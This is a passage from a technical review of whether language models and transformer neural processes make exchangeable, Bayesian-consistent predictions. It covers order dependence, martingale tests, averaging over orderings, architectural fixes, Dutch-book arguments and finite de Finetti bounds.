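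The effect was larger when the prompt contained passages of evidence whose order shouldn't matter. Across 3,059 questions with 3 to 60 passages each, averaging over passage orders improved predictions by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.010 for Llama 3.1 8B. Results for one model may therefore not generalize to another, even one of similar size.

### Repeated answers to one question

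Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, object that generating random numbers is far from how people normally use language models. They instructed Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a list, and recorded each option's probability after every answer. In their example with Llama, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the list started with five answers that the model had produced independently.

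Kim and colleagues interpret the settled distribution as a coherent belief, but they acknowledge that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property and don't guarantee it. For example, the copying rule described earlier has perfectly stable averages when it starts from an empty context, yet it isn't a martingale.

The settled distribution can also be worse than the model's ordinary answer. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, Llama chose the right option on 78 per cent of questions when asked directly, but its unseeded roll-outs favoured the right option on only 50 per cent. With five seed answers, the figure returned to 78 per cent. Asking for a list of answers seems to have changed the task, so the early drift may reflect the list format more than how the model updates on evidence.

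### Stated beliefs and explicit calculation

Other studies compare changes in a model's beliefs with the changes that Bayes' rule predicts. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measures the correlation between the two. Across five model families, the correlation was higher for larger models and for those with better benchmark scores. But a model that always changed its beliefs twice as much as it should would still get a perfect correlation. This is a serious limitation because the larger models in the coin-toss experiments often changed their beliefs too much.

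*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the same measure to games with hidden information. The models' updating was approximately Bayesian in the early rounds but deteriorated over longer games.

Samanta and colleagues tested something closer to the hidden-concept hypothesis. They described four types of film viewer, showed each model 50 ratings from one viewer, and asked it to infer the viewer's type and predict their rating of another film. The table shows how far the models' answers were from the Bayesian answers, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the maximum distance).

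| Model | Distance for viewer type | Distance for next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.47 | 0.66 |

The largest models came closest to the Bayesian reference on the type but were among the furthest from it on the rating. If the models predicted ratings by inferring a hidden type and averaging over the possibilities, the two columns should improve together. Part of the gap arises because the prompts gave only the average rating for each type, whereas the Bayesian reference used the full distribution. But all the models had this disadvantage, so it doesn't readily explain why the larger ones did worse on the rating.

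Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models do much better when they write out their reasoning before answering. In one task, the model received a prior over eight invented protein classes and the probability of each possible result of six experiments. It then chose experiments and stated its posterior after each result. Without written reasoning, each of the five models tested gave the true class a final probability that averaged at least 30 percentage points below a Bayesian agent's. With reasoning, the newer models' posteriors were almost exact, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian agent throughout.

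In a harder version, the posterior had no exact formula. Without access to code, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but made up the results. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

These results show that models can carry out Bayesian calculations when the prompt supplies the prior and the likelihood, but not that the models' ordinary predictions are implicitly Bayesian. Filbry and colleagues also did not test the effect of order.

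In another experiment, more relevant to consistency between contexts, they asked for the probabilities of related events and checked whether a bettor could use the answers to guarantee a profit. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the bettor could do this in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and type of inconsistency. When they asked all the questions in one conversation, the bettor could do it in 10 per cent of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Exchangeability also requires forecasts made in different contexts to agree, so consistency within one conversation is not enough.

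The newest models in these studies, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were used only in the tests of stated beliefs. The order tests used Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and the newest model in a martingale test was OLMo 3 7B. None of the studies covers the leading models of late 2026. One obstacle is that most of the tests need the probability of each possible next token, which Gupta and colleagues could not get from closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude.

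### Why the forecasts depend on order

Chlon and colleagues trace order dependence to position encodings, which give a transformer each token's position in the text. In a version of Qwen 2.5 7B without instruction tuning, they restarted the position count at each example, which hid the order of the examples. The variance of the forecasts across orderings fell from 0.0051 to 0.00024, while the log loss rose by only 0.02 nats. In a task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats, so the model uses order information when the task depends on it.

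Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers on coin tosses. The variance across orderings was zero to within numerical precision without position encodings, and between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ with them. They conclude that order dependence comes from the encoding rather than the architecture. But their networks combined the tosses in a way that ignored order unless an encoding supplied it. Language models use causal masking, which can make order matter even without position encodings.

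The small networks' variance was also thousands of times lower than Qwen's, even with encodings. This comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that the training data matter more than the encodings. The small networks learned from data whose order carried no information, whereas Qwen learned from text.

Instruction tuning cannot be the main cause, because models without it also depended on the order of examples or failed martingale tests. It is unclear whether it makes the problem worse. The poor results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggest that it does, but in Gupta and colleagues' fits, instruction tuning shortened the memory of Gemma and Llama and lengthened that of Mistral.

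A model's predictions may also reflect uncertainty about what kind of text it is continuing. After four zeros and ones, Qwen 2.5 7B gave about 9 per cent of its probability to something other than a 0 or a 1. After 256, this fell to 0.04 per cent. Such uncertainty could explain why Kim and colleagues saw drift at the start of a list and why seed answers reduced it. It could also contribute to the drift in long roll-outs.

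Or a model may reasonably treat the data as possibly not independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), since many sequences in its training text are not. Falck and colleagues told the models that the data were i.i.d., but this may have had little effect, since statements about a coin's bias had little effect on models without instruction tuning. A forecaster unsure whether the tosses are i.i.d. could reasonably give recent ones more weight. But that uncertainty alone doesn't explain why Llama 2 and Mistral drifted steadily towards 1, which would require expecting later tosses to be more likely to be 1.

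A Bayesian forecaster who had allowed for a changing coin would mostly have abandoned that possibility after several hundred tosses with no sign of change. The order of the symbols still seemed to account for most of Qwen's small error after 256 symbols, which is weak evidence against the idea that Qwen was allowing for a change. A better test would be to fit Gupta and colleagues' discount, γ, to tosses of an unchanging coin at several context lengths. If the models discount old tosses because the coin might change, γ should approach 1 as the context grows, but if they just have a short memory, it should stay about the same.

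## Can order dependence be removed from a predictor?

Averaging an order-dependent predictor's distribution over all orderings of the data makes it exchangeable without changing the network. Using this symmetrised distribution can't increase the expected log loss on exchangeable data, but it takes a lot of computation. Researchers have also tried to train or design networks that depend less on order.

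### Averaging over shuffles

The average must be taken over the joint probabilities of whole sequences. Mortimer et al. and Chlon et al. instead shuffled only the context and averaged the forecasts of the next observation, which takes less compute. The averaged forecast doesn't depend on the order of the context, but the probability of a whole sequence can still depend on its order. For example, the majority rule's forecasts already don't depend on the order of the context, yet the rule gives 110 a higher probability (0.045) than 101 or 011 (0.025 each). Averaging the joint probabilities gives all three sequences 0.032.

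To forecast the next observation y from the symmetrised distribution, one treats each order π as a separate forecaster and weights it by the probability it gave to the past:

q̂(y | past) = Σ_π w_π · q_π(y | past), with w_π proportional to q_π(past)

Suppose the only symbol so far is a 1. If the old symbol comes first, the two-symbol rule gives it probability 0.5 and forecasts another 1 with probability 0.8. If the new symbol comes first, the old one is in second place, where a 1 has probability 0.6, and the new symbol is a 1 with probability 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. The average of the two forecasts, weighted by the probability each order gives the old symbol, is (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.67)/1.1, or 0.73. When the new symbol isn't last, the rule has to score the sequence once for each value that symbol could take, so forecasting takes more computation than scoring a finished dataset.

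A network with a causal mask can score a whole sequence in a single pass, so scoring it in K orders takes K passes. A standard neural process or prior-fitted network has to process the context again after each observation, so K orders of n observations take K × n passes. For 40 observations and 128 orders, that is 5,120 passes instead of 128. The result is only approximately exchangeable, because 128 orders are only a sample of the possible orders.

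The user also has to fix the length of the sequence in advance. After one head, the symmetrised majority rule gives another head a probability of 0.90 if the average covers two tosses, but 0.87 if it covers three. Recomputing the average for each new length restores order dependence, because the resulting forecasts give 110 a probability of 0.033 and 101 a probability of 0.025. Averaging over shuffles therefore suits a dataset of known size better than an open-ended stream.

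In *Efficient Autoregressive Inference for Transformer Probabilistic Models*, Hassan, Loka and colleagues (2025) tested averaging over prediction orders on recordings of electrical activity in the brain (EEG). Their networks predicted the 16 time points after the context, either in time order or in 128 random orders, and they averaged the joint densities from the random orders. Compared with time order, averaging raised the log-likelihood per target from 0.85 to 1.07 for TNP-D, the standard transformer neural process, and from 1.14 to 1.23 for TNP-A, the version trained to predict targets one at a time.

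Some of this gain may come from avoiding time order rather than from averaging. The networks were trained to fill random gaps, and a random order lets them predict a distant point early and then fill in the points before it, whereas in time order they have to extrapolate every point.

### Shuffled training data and penalties

Ye and Namkoong compared several ways of making a transformer less dependent on order. They used linear regression with weights drawn from a normal prior, so they could compute the exact Bayesian forecast. Their baseline was a GPT-2 network with 9 million parameters.

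The simplest change was to shuffle each training sequence. Tests with 16, 32 and 64 permutations showed no significant difference. Shuffling is unlikely to help much here because the simulator draws the observations independently once it has chosen the weights, so every order is already equally likely and the ideal predictor stays the same. Shuffling should be more useful when real data are scarce and come in an arbitrary fixed order.

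They also tried adding a penalty to the training loss:

λ · Σₜ KL(forecast for the next observation ‖ forecast for the one after it)

Both forecasts use the same context and the same input, so the penalty is zero for a rule with the martingale property. The penalty doesn't measure order dependence directly. It would be zero for the moving average discussed earlier, even though that rule's joint probabilities depend on order.

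The penalty also requires a lot of computation. The network doesn't output a two-step-ahead forecast, so Ye and Namkoong simulated the next observation 50 times, averaged the forecasts that followed, and approximated the result with a normal distribution. The sampling had to be run in parallel, and they trained on eight GPUs.

### Masks

Ye and Namkoong's third method, a small network called the Exchangeable Transformer, worked best. It has about 220,000 parameters and no position encodings. Each token holds an input and its output, and attends only to itself and earlier tokens. After training on sequences of 8 observations, the network predicted well on much longer ones, whereas the original GPT-2 did poorly. Removing GPT-2's position encodings also helped.

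The Exchangeable Transformer's design does not guarantee exchangeability. Its mask is causal, so from the second layer onwards the representation of each point depends on which points came before it. Ye and Namkoong measured how well the model predicted but did not measure how much its predictions depended on order. The model differed from GPT-2 in size and in how it packed the data into tokens, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the mask.

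Training length also had a large effect. The table shows the KL divergence between the exact posterior over the regression weights and the posterior recovered from the network's roll-outs.

| Training length | 1 feature | 2 features | 4 features | 8 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.65 | 7.96 | 7.19 | 12.61 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 1.09 | 3.64 | 6.19 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 128 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

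With eight features and the same mask, training on 128 observations instead of 8 reduced the divergence by a factor of about 33.

Whether a simple one-layer transformer is exchangeable depends on its weights. Ye and Namkoong also wrote that it is exchangeable whatever its weights, because attention ignores order, but a small example shows that this is wrong. Suppose the outputs share an unknown mean with prior variance 1, and each has noise with variance 1. After a first output y₁, the exact forecast for the second has mean y₁/2 and variance 1.5. A network with badly chosen weights might have the right variance but a mean of y₁/4. Under its joint distribution, the first output has variance 2 and the second has variance 1.5 + 2/16, or 1.625, but an exchangeable distribution must give both the same variance.

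Namkoong's group later corrected this. In *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier work, including the group's own, had confused ignoring the order of the context with exchangeability. They then tested whether ignoring context order is useful anyway by training pairs of four-layer transformers on functions from a Gaussian process. The networks in each pair differed only in the attention mask. One let all context points attend to one another, which makes forecasts independent of context order, and the other used a causal mask.

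On sequences no longer than those in training, the two masks performed about equally well, but the causal network needed up to 20 per cent less training or data. When the networks trained on 15 observations and then predicted longer sequences, the causal network's log loss was about 10 per cent better. That percentage is hard to interpret, because the log loss of continuous data depends on the units of measurement. The causal network also did better at active learning, in which a model chooses which points to have labelled. It needed less computation too, because the attention computation for predicting T observations one at a time grows like T² with a causal mask and T³ with the other mask.

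Hassan and colleagues found the opposite. Predictions on Gaussian-process functions became substantially worse when they replaced their order-free processing of the context with a plain transformer that read it as a sequence. They drew functions from several kinds of Gaussian process with varying settings, whereas Mittal and colleagues used one kind with fixed settings, so Hassan and colleagues' task may have been harder for a causal network. Training may also matter, because the incremental transformer neural process matched its order-free counterpart only when it was trained to predict every point in a sequence.

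### Exchangeable by construction

BRUNO, which Korshunova and colleagues built in 2018, is exchangeable without averaging or special training. For each feature that its invertible network computes, the model assumes that all observations have the same mean μ and variance v, and that any two of them have the same covariance ρ. These assumptions don't depend on position, so the joint distribution of the features is exchangeable. Converting it to a distribution over the original data multiplies it by one factor per observation. Each factor depends only on its own observation, so their product doesn't depend on order either.

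The forecasts still come from a simple recurrent update. After the n-th feature value zₙ, the forecast mean changes from μₙ to

μₙ₊₁ = (1 − dₙ) · μₙ + dₙ · zₙ, where dₙ = ρ / (v + (n − 1)ρ)

If v is 1 and ρ is 1/3, the steps dₙ are 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, as in the coin formula. The total computation grows in proportion to the number of observations, whereas exact inference in a general Gaussian process grows with the cube of that number. Unlike a symmetrised rule, BRUNO is exchangeable at every length at once, so de Finetti's theorem applies and BRUNO's predictions follow from a single prior.

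This guarantee limits the model's flexibility. The invertible network can be complicated, but it is the same for every dataset, and only the simple feature model responds to the context. The feature model treats the features as independent, so BRUNO cannot learn from the context that two of them are correlated in this dataset. Each feature's forecast is a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal, whose centre and width depend on the context. If half the images in a context showed one digit and half showed another, the forecast for each feature would still have a single peak, even if the two digits had very different values of that feature. The invertible network also requires continuous data, so Korshunova and colleagues had to add random noise to whole-number pixel values.

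### The causal buffer

Hassan and colleagues combined an order-free context with faster joint prediction. Their network processes the original context once, with every point attending to every other, and stores the result. As it predicts new targets, it adds each one to a causal buffer. Each entry attends to the stored context and to earlier entries, but the context never attends to the buffer, so the stored result can be reused.

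For N context points and K targets, this reduces the attention computation from about K(N + K)² to N² + NK + K². With 1,024 context points and 16 targets, that is a reduction to about one sixteenth. In practice, sampling was 3 to 20 times faster than with TNP-D or TNP-A used one target at a time, and memory use at this context size was 6 to 7 times lower.

The table shows log-likelihoods per target for 16 targets, with joint densities averaged over 128 orders. The first column is for TNP-D, and the others are for a network trained with the buffer. In the third column, after every four targets, the network adds them to the context and processes it again.

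| Task | Targets predicted independently | Buffer holds all 16 targets | Buffer holds 4 at a time | No buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process functions | 2.22 | 2.51 | 2.55 | 2.56 |
| Sawtooth functions | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Filling gaps in EEG | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Forecasting EEG | −0.74 | 0.85 | 1.17 | 1.21 |

The buffer costs little accuracy except in EEG forecasting, where using it for only four targets at a time recovers most of the loss.

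Predictions depend on the order of the targets in the buffer but not on the order of the original context. The buffer's order matters both because of its position encodings and because the causal mask makes each entry depend on those before it. Removing the encodings made no significant difference to accuracy. Hassan and colleagues note that moving the buffer's contents into the context restores invariance. Later forecasts then no longer depend on the order of the observations so far, but the joint probability the network has already given those observations still does. The move can also change the next forecast even though no new data have arrived.

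### Accuracy and uncertainty

Removing order dependence can make predictions much worse. One-pass predictions, for example, are exactly exchangeable but treat the targets as independent. For K normally distributed observations with an unknown mean, Mittal and colleagues show that this adds

½ [K log(1 + s) − log(1 + Ks)]

to the expected log loss, where s is the variance of the unknown mean, given the context, divided by the noise variance. With ten targets and s = 1, the extra loss is 2.3 nats.

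Relying on single forecasts also led to worse decisions. In a two-armed bandit problem, Mittal and colleagues used Thompson sampling with either one simulated reward per arm or the average of a 100-step roll-out. Roll-outs reduced regret (the reward lost by not always choosing the better arm) by up to 60 per cent. In active learning, roll-outs achieved the same accuracy with nearly ten times fewer labels. A model that relies on single forecasts wastes labels on points that are merely noisy. The roll-outs helped even though the networks producing them were not guaranteed to be exchangeable.

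The clearest evidence that reducing order dependence helps comes from averaging over orders, because the network stays the same and only the number of orders changes. Hassan and colleagues estimated the log probability that two models of human perception gave to 30 datasets of 400 trials each. Compared with values from an established method, the typical error was 87 nats for independent predictions, 3.1 for TNP-D used one target at a time, and 3.6 with the buffer. The last two figures used 128 orders, and the errors were larger with fewer orders.

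The comparisons between masks are harder to interpret because neither Mittal and colleagues nor Hassan and colleagues reported how much each network's joint predictions depended on order. The penalty experiment is weak evidence that consistency and accuracy can conflict. Ye and Namkoong tried values of λ from 0.001 to 100 and chose 0.1 for its low validation loss, so stronger penalties apparently didn't improve the predictions. Measuring the KL gap at each value of λ would show whether the stronger penalties made the network more exchangeable.

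## What does a good or bad score say about probabilistic coherence?

De Finetti treated a forecaster's probabilities as prices to test whether they are consistent. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A forecaster who gives the event probability 0.3 should be willing to buy or sell the ticket for 0.3. A combination of such trades that loses the forecaster money whatever happens is called a Dutch book, and the forecaster is coherent if nobody can construct one.

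Coherence in this sense is a weaker requirement than exchangeability. A prediction rule can depend strongly on the order of the data and still be coherent.

### Order dependence without incoherence

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti showed that prices violating the laws of probability allow a Dutch book. As *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) recounts, prices that obey those laws do not allow one. Every prediction rule defines a joint distribution, and its forecast after any context is that distribution conditioned on the context. If all the rule's prices come from this distribution, no Dutch book against it exists.

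The two-symbol rule discussed earlier, for example, is coherent. Its KL gap of 0.017 nats shows only that it differs from every exchangeable source. That difference might be an advantage in predicting weather. If 1 stands for a rainy day, the rule gives rain a probability of 0.8 after a rainy day and 0.4 after a dry one, which is reasonable in many places.

Falck and colleagues write that a system without the martingale property cannot be Bayesian. This is true for the Bayesian models they consider, which treat the observations as i.i.d. given some unknown parameter. But a Bayesian forecaster with a prior over Markov chains would generally fail their test, even though it applies Bayes' rule exactly.

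How to interpret a bad score therefore depends on how the model was trained. For a transformer trained only on simulated coin tosses, a positive KL gap is an approximation error. For a language model, the same gap could reflect reasonable doubt about whether the data are i.i.d. But if the prompt states that the order is uninformative, a language model with this gap has failed to make full use of the prompt.

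### Two prices for one event

A network is incoherent if it gives the same event two different probabilities. Neural processes and prior-fitted networks can do this because they can forecast several observations either in one pass or one at a time. For two tosses of a coin whose bias has a uniform prior, even a perfectly trained network gives two heads a probability of 1/4 in one pass but 1/3 one toss at a time. A bettor who can trade at both prices buys a ticket on two heads for 1/4, sells one for 1/3, and keeps the difference of 1/12 whatever the outcome.

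Each of the two joint forecasts is coherent by itself, and the Dutch book works only if someone trades on both. It doesn't work against a user who always predicts one toss at a time.

A bettor can also exploit the conflict over time. Suppose the bettor can trade at the network's one-pass prices before the first toss and at its updated forecast afterwards. The bettor buys a ticket on two heads for 1/4 and sells two thirds of a ticket on a first head for 1/3, which leaves 1/12 in hand. If the first toss is tails, both tickets are worthless and the bettor keeps the 1/12. If it is heads, the bettor owes 2/3, but the ticket on two heads now pays out if the second toss is heads, so it sells for 2/3. The bettor again keeps the 1/12.

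The philosopher David Lewis used a Dutch book of this kind to argue that forecasters should update by conditioning. In *The diachronic Bayesian*, Vovk (2023) points out a weakness in such arguments: the bettor must know the later price in advance. A weather forecaster receives new data from around the world overnight, so tomorrow's forecast need not equal today's forecast conditioned on today's weather. Vovk proves that for any series of forecasts and outcomes, some probability model could have produced exactly those forecasts by conditioning on the information available at each step, so coherence alone does not restrict how the forecasts change.

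This defence doesn't help a network with fixed weights that receives only the observations. Anyone who can run the network can try both possible first tosses and learn its later prices in advance. A language model that can search the web between forecasts is more like the weather forecaster.

Vovk proposes a test for forecasters whose later prices are unknown. A bettor starts with a capital of 1 and may never let it fall below zero. If the capital grows very large, that is evidence against the forecasts. The bettor can profit either by predicting the outcomes better than the forecaster does or by betting on the difference between each new forecast and the previous forecast conditioned on the latest outcome. If all the prices come from a rule's own joint distribution, this difference is always zero, so the bettor can profit only by predicting better.

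### Betting on the order

As mentioned earlier, Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that a bettor can easily exploit an agent whose prediction rule is not implicitly Bayesian. Since an order-dependent rule may be coherent, a result of this kind needs further assumptions. The following three are enough for a simple version:

- The agent buys and sells tickets on whole sequences, at the probabilities given by its rule's joint distribution.
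- The bettor knows the rule.
- The source of the data is exchangeable.

If the rule is not exchangeable, it gives some sequence a lower probability than one of its reorderings. The bettor buys a ticket on the cheaper sequence and sells a ticket on the more expensive one. The source produces both equally often, so the payouts cancel on average, and the bettor's expected profit is the difference in price.

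With the two-symbol rule, the bettor buys a ticket on 10 for 0.1 and sells one on 01 for 0.2. The table shows the results when the true source is the uniform-prior coin formula and when it is the rule itself.

| Sequence | Bettor's profit | Probability, coin formula | Probability, two-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1/6 | 0.1 |
| 01 | −0.9 | 1/6 | 0.2 |
| 11 or 00 | 0.1 | 2/3 | 0.7 |
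| Average profit | | 0.1 | 0 |

The bettor expects to make 0.1 per round from any exchangeable source, without knowing which one it is. The bet needs two tickets because, as *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) notes, exchangeability alone doesn't determine the probabilities of the sequences. A ticket on 10 bought by itself for 0.1 would lose money on average if the coin landed heads 95 per cent of the time, because 10 would then have a probability of only 0.0475.

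Unlike a Dutch book, this bet can lose. If the coin formula generates the data, the bettor loses 0.9 in a sixth of the rounds. Over 100 independent rounds, the expected profit is then 10, with a standard deviation of about 5.8, and the chance of a net loss is roughly 3 per cent. If the two-symbol rule generates the data, the expected profit is zero.

A more careful bettor can avoid the risk of ruin by spreading the capital over all four sequences in proportion to the symmetrised distribution. The capital then grows by half after 10, shrinks by a quarter after 01, and otherwise stays the same. Its logarithm grows by an average of 0.0196 per round, so the capital doubles about every 35 rounds. This growth rate equals the log loss saved by symmetrising, which was calculated earlier for this rule. The log loss saved therefore measures how fast a bettor who knows only that the data are exchangeable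 could make money from the rule.

Vovk would call the rule's weakness a lack of agreement with reality, which is different from incoherence.

### If the bettor can choose the order

The bet becomes a Dutch book if the bettor can trade on the same observations in two different orders. Suppose the observations are the results of two patients, Ann and Ben, and 1 stands for recovery. If Ann's result comes first, the event that Ann recovers and Ben does not is the sequence 10, and a bet on it costs 0.1. If Ben's result comes first, the same event is the sequence 01, and the bet costs 0.2. A bettor who can buy at 0.1 and sell at 0.2 before seeing any results is certain to make 0.1, even if the source is not exchangeable.

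The agent has given two answers to the same question, as happened with the network's one-pass and one-at-a-time forecasts. An agent that commits to a single order beforehand avoids this. But in many applications the observations have no natural order, and two users might query the same model with the same records sorted differently.

Whether a bettor can exploit an agent also depends on which bets are allowed. *The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) studies a hostile principal who screens an agent who updates imperfectly. The principal can make the agent's expected loss as large as they like if the agent's beliefs move further than Bayes' rule requires, but cannot exploit the agent at all if they move less.

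If tickets can be traded freely, however, underreacting also loses money. Suppose an agent starts with the coin formula's joint distribution, but after a first head it raises its forecast only to 0.6 instead of 2/3. The bettor sells the agent a ticket on two heads for 1/3, then covers it with two successive bets that cost 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.3 in total, which guarantees the bettor a profit of 0.033.

Most networks never face an opponent of this kind. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* accepts that Dutch book arguments are open to question. But it adds that adversaries might construct such situations for a deployed system, and that following the laws of probability may be easier than proving that no adversary could do this. For a network that fills gaps in temperature records, lost accuracy is a more practical concern than the risk of exploitation.

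### Rules that pass without learning

The constant rule, which always forecasts heads with probability 1/2, has a KL gap of zero, as does any other fixed forecast. Such a rule is exchangeable but can still lose heavily to a bettor who knows nothing about the coin. Suppose the bettor starts with a capital of 1, and 100 tosses produce 80 heads. Before each toss, the bettor splits the capital between heads and tails in proportion to the coin formula's forecasts, and bets at the constant rule's price of 1/2. The bettor ends with about 23 million, whatever order the heads came in.

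The constant rule is also badly calibrated on this coin, since events it gives a 50 per cent probability happen 80 per cent of the time. A KL gap of zero is not evidence of calibration, because the gap compares the rule only with its own symmetrised version.

### Exchangeable sequences that no prior explains

De Finetti's theorem requires exchangeability at every length, but a test covers only one length or a few. A rule can therefore have a KL gap of exactly zero in a test without matching any Bayesian model of i.i.d. data.

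The two-ball urn described earlier, for example, gives 10 and 01 a probability of 1/2 each, which no prior over coins can reproduce. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, credit the example to Diaconis.

The two draws are negatively correlated because drawing the 1 makes the next ball a 0. Under any prior over coins, the covariance between two tosses equals the variance of θ, which cannot be negative. A negative covariance between future observations is therefore a sign that a rule doesn't match any such prior.

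Testing one more observation would show that the urn rule is not exchangeable over three symbols. Any three binary symbols include two that are the same, so an exchangeable distribution over three symbols must sometimes produce 11 or 00 in the first two positions, which the urn rule never does. If its forecast for a third symbol is 1/2, its KL gap rises from zero to 0.405 nats.

Diaconis and Freedman worked out how far a finite exchangeable sequence can be from a Bayesian model in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). Take the first k of n exchangeable observations. There is a mixture of i.i.d. models for which no event's probability differs from its true value by more than

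k(k − 1) / (2n)

If each observation has only c possible values, the difference is also at most ck/n. (The paper's own figures are twice as large because it defines distance as twice the largest difference.)

The formula comes from imagining an urn of n balls, one for each observation. Once we know how often each value occurs, exchangeability makes every order equally likely, as if someone drew all the balls without replacement. Drawing with replacement would give i.i.d. observations. The first k draws differ between the two procedures only if drawing with replacement picks the same ball twice. Each of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs of draws does so with probability 1/n.

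For the two-ball urn, k and n are both 2, so the limit is 1/2. The urn reaches this limit because it gives 10 and 01 a total probability of 1, whereas a mixture of coins gives them at most 1/2.

The table shows the smaller of the two limits for binary data.

| Observations of interest | Exchangeable up to 40 | Exchangeable up to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
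| 40 | No useful limit | 0.08 |

A KL gap of zero over 40 tosses guarantees that the first two or three forecasts are close to those of some Bayesian model, but we can conclude almost nothing from it about all 40 together. The guarantee would extend to all 40 only if the rule were exchangeable over a much longer sequence.

Berta, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis (2023), in *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems*, give a limit in terms of KL divergence, which is

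k(k − 1) log c / (2(n − k + 1))

For the first five of 1,000 exchangeable tosses, this is 0.007 nats.

Real networks have KL gaps above zero, which adds a second source of error. By Pinsker's inequality, if the KL gap is g nats, a rule and its symmetrised version differ by at most √(g/2) in the probability they give any event. Suppose a network has a total gap of 0.02 nats over 1,000 tosses. Its probabilities for the first five tosses are then within 0.11 of some Bayesian model's, with 0.10 coming from the gap and 0.01 from the finite length. But if the gap were 0.001 nats per toss, the total would be 1 nat and the bound would be about 0.72, which is nearly useless. Longer tests reduce the error from finite length, but they can also increase the total gap.

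### Other contexts and the network's internals

A good score also applies only to the contexts tested. A rule could follow the coin formula for 40 tosses and then switch to the moving average discussed earlier. Its KL gap would be zero over the first 40 tosses and positive over longer sequences.

Tests on real data can also miss faults that appear when the model generates its own data. Suppose a rule follows the coin formula, except that it copies the latest toss when the context has at least ten tosses and fewer than a fifth are heads. Testing it on coins that land heads 70 per cent of the time would almost never reveal the fault. But a quarter of the rule's roll-outs from an empty context would trigger it within the first eleven tosses, because the coin formula makes a very low number of heads as likely as any other number.

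Even perfect agreement with a Bayesian model on every context would not show that a network computes a posterior. A program that contains only the coin formula makes the right forecasts by counting heads and tails. Under the uniform prior, those two counts determine the whole posterior, so a researcher who found them inside a network could describe them as a stored posterior or just as two counts. No measure based on predictions can settle which description is right, because that depends on how the rest of the network uses the counts.

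The table compares the measures when the order of the data carries no information. For regression, it assumes that the inputs alone reveal nothing about the task, because otherwise even an exactly Bayesian forecaster can fail.

| Measure | What it needs | What it can refute | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance across orders | Real data scored in several orders | Exchangeability | A good prior, or consistency on other data |
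| KL gap | Sequences from the model, scored in several orders | Exchangeability | Accuracy, or a match with any prior over i.i.d. models |
| Log loss saved by symmetrising | Real data scored in several orders | Exchangeability | Consistency in roll-outs |
| Hybrid KL gap | Forecasts on real data in several orders, and samples from them | Nothing by itself, since exact Bayesian forecasters also score above zero | Exchangeability |
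| Drift and covariance statistics | Many roll-outs and a Bayesian reference | The martingale property, and so exchangeability | Exchangeability, since the moving average passes |
| Prior and posterior recovered from roll-outs | Long roll-outs from an empty context and from the data | The claim that Bayes' rule connects the two | Consistency on contexts not tested |
| Conditioning consistency gap | Forecasts before and after adding one observation | Agreement between one-pass and one-at-a-time predictions | Whether the update follows Bayes' rule |
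| Distance from exact Bayesian forecasts | A known prior with forecasts one can compute | Agreement with that prior | Agreement on contexts not tested |
| Log loss | Real data | Claims about accuracy | Exchangeability or coherence |
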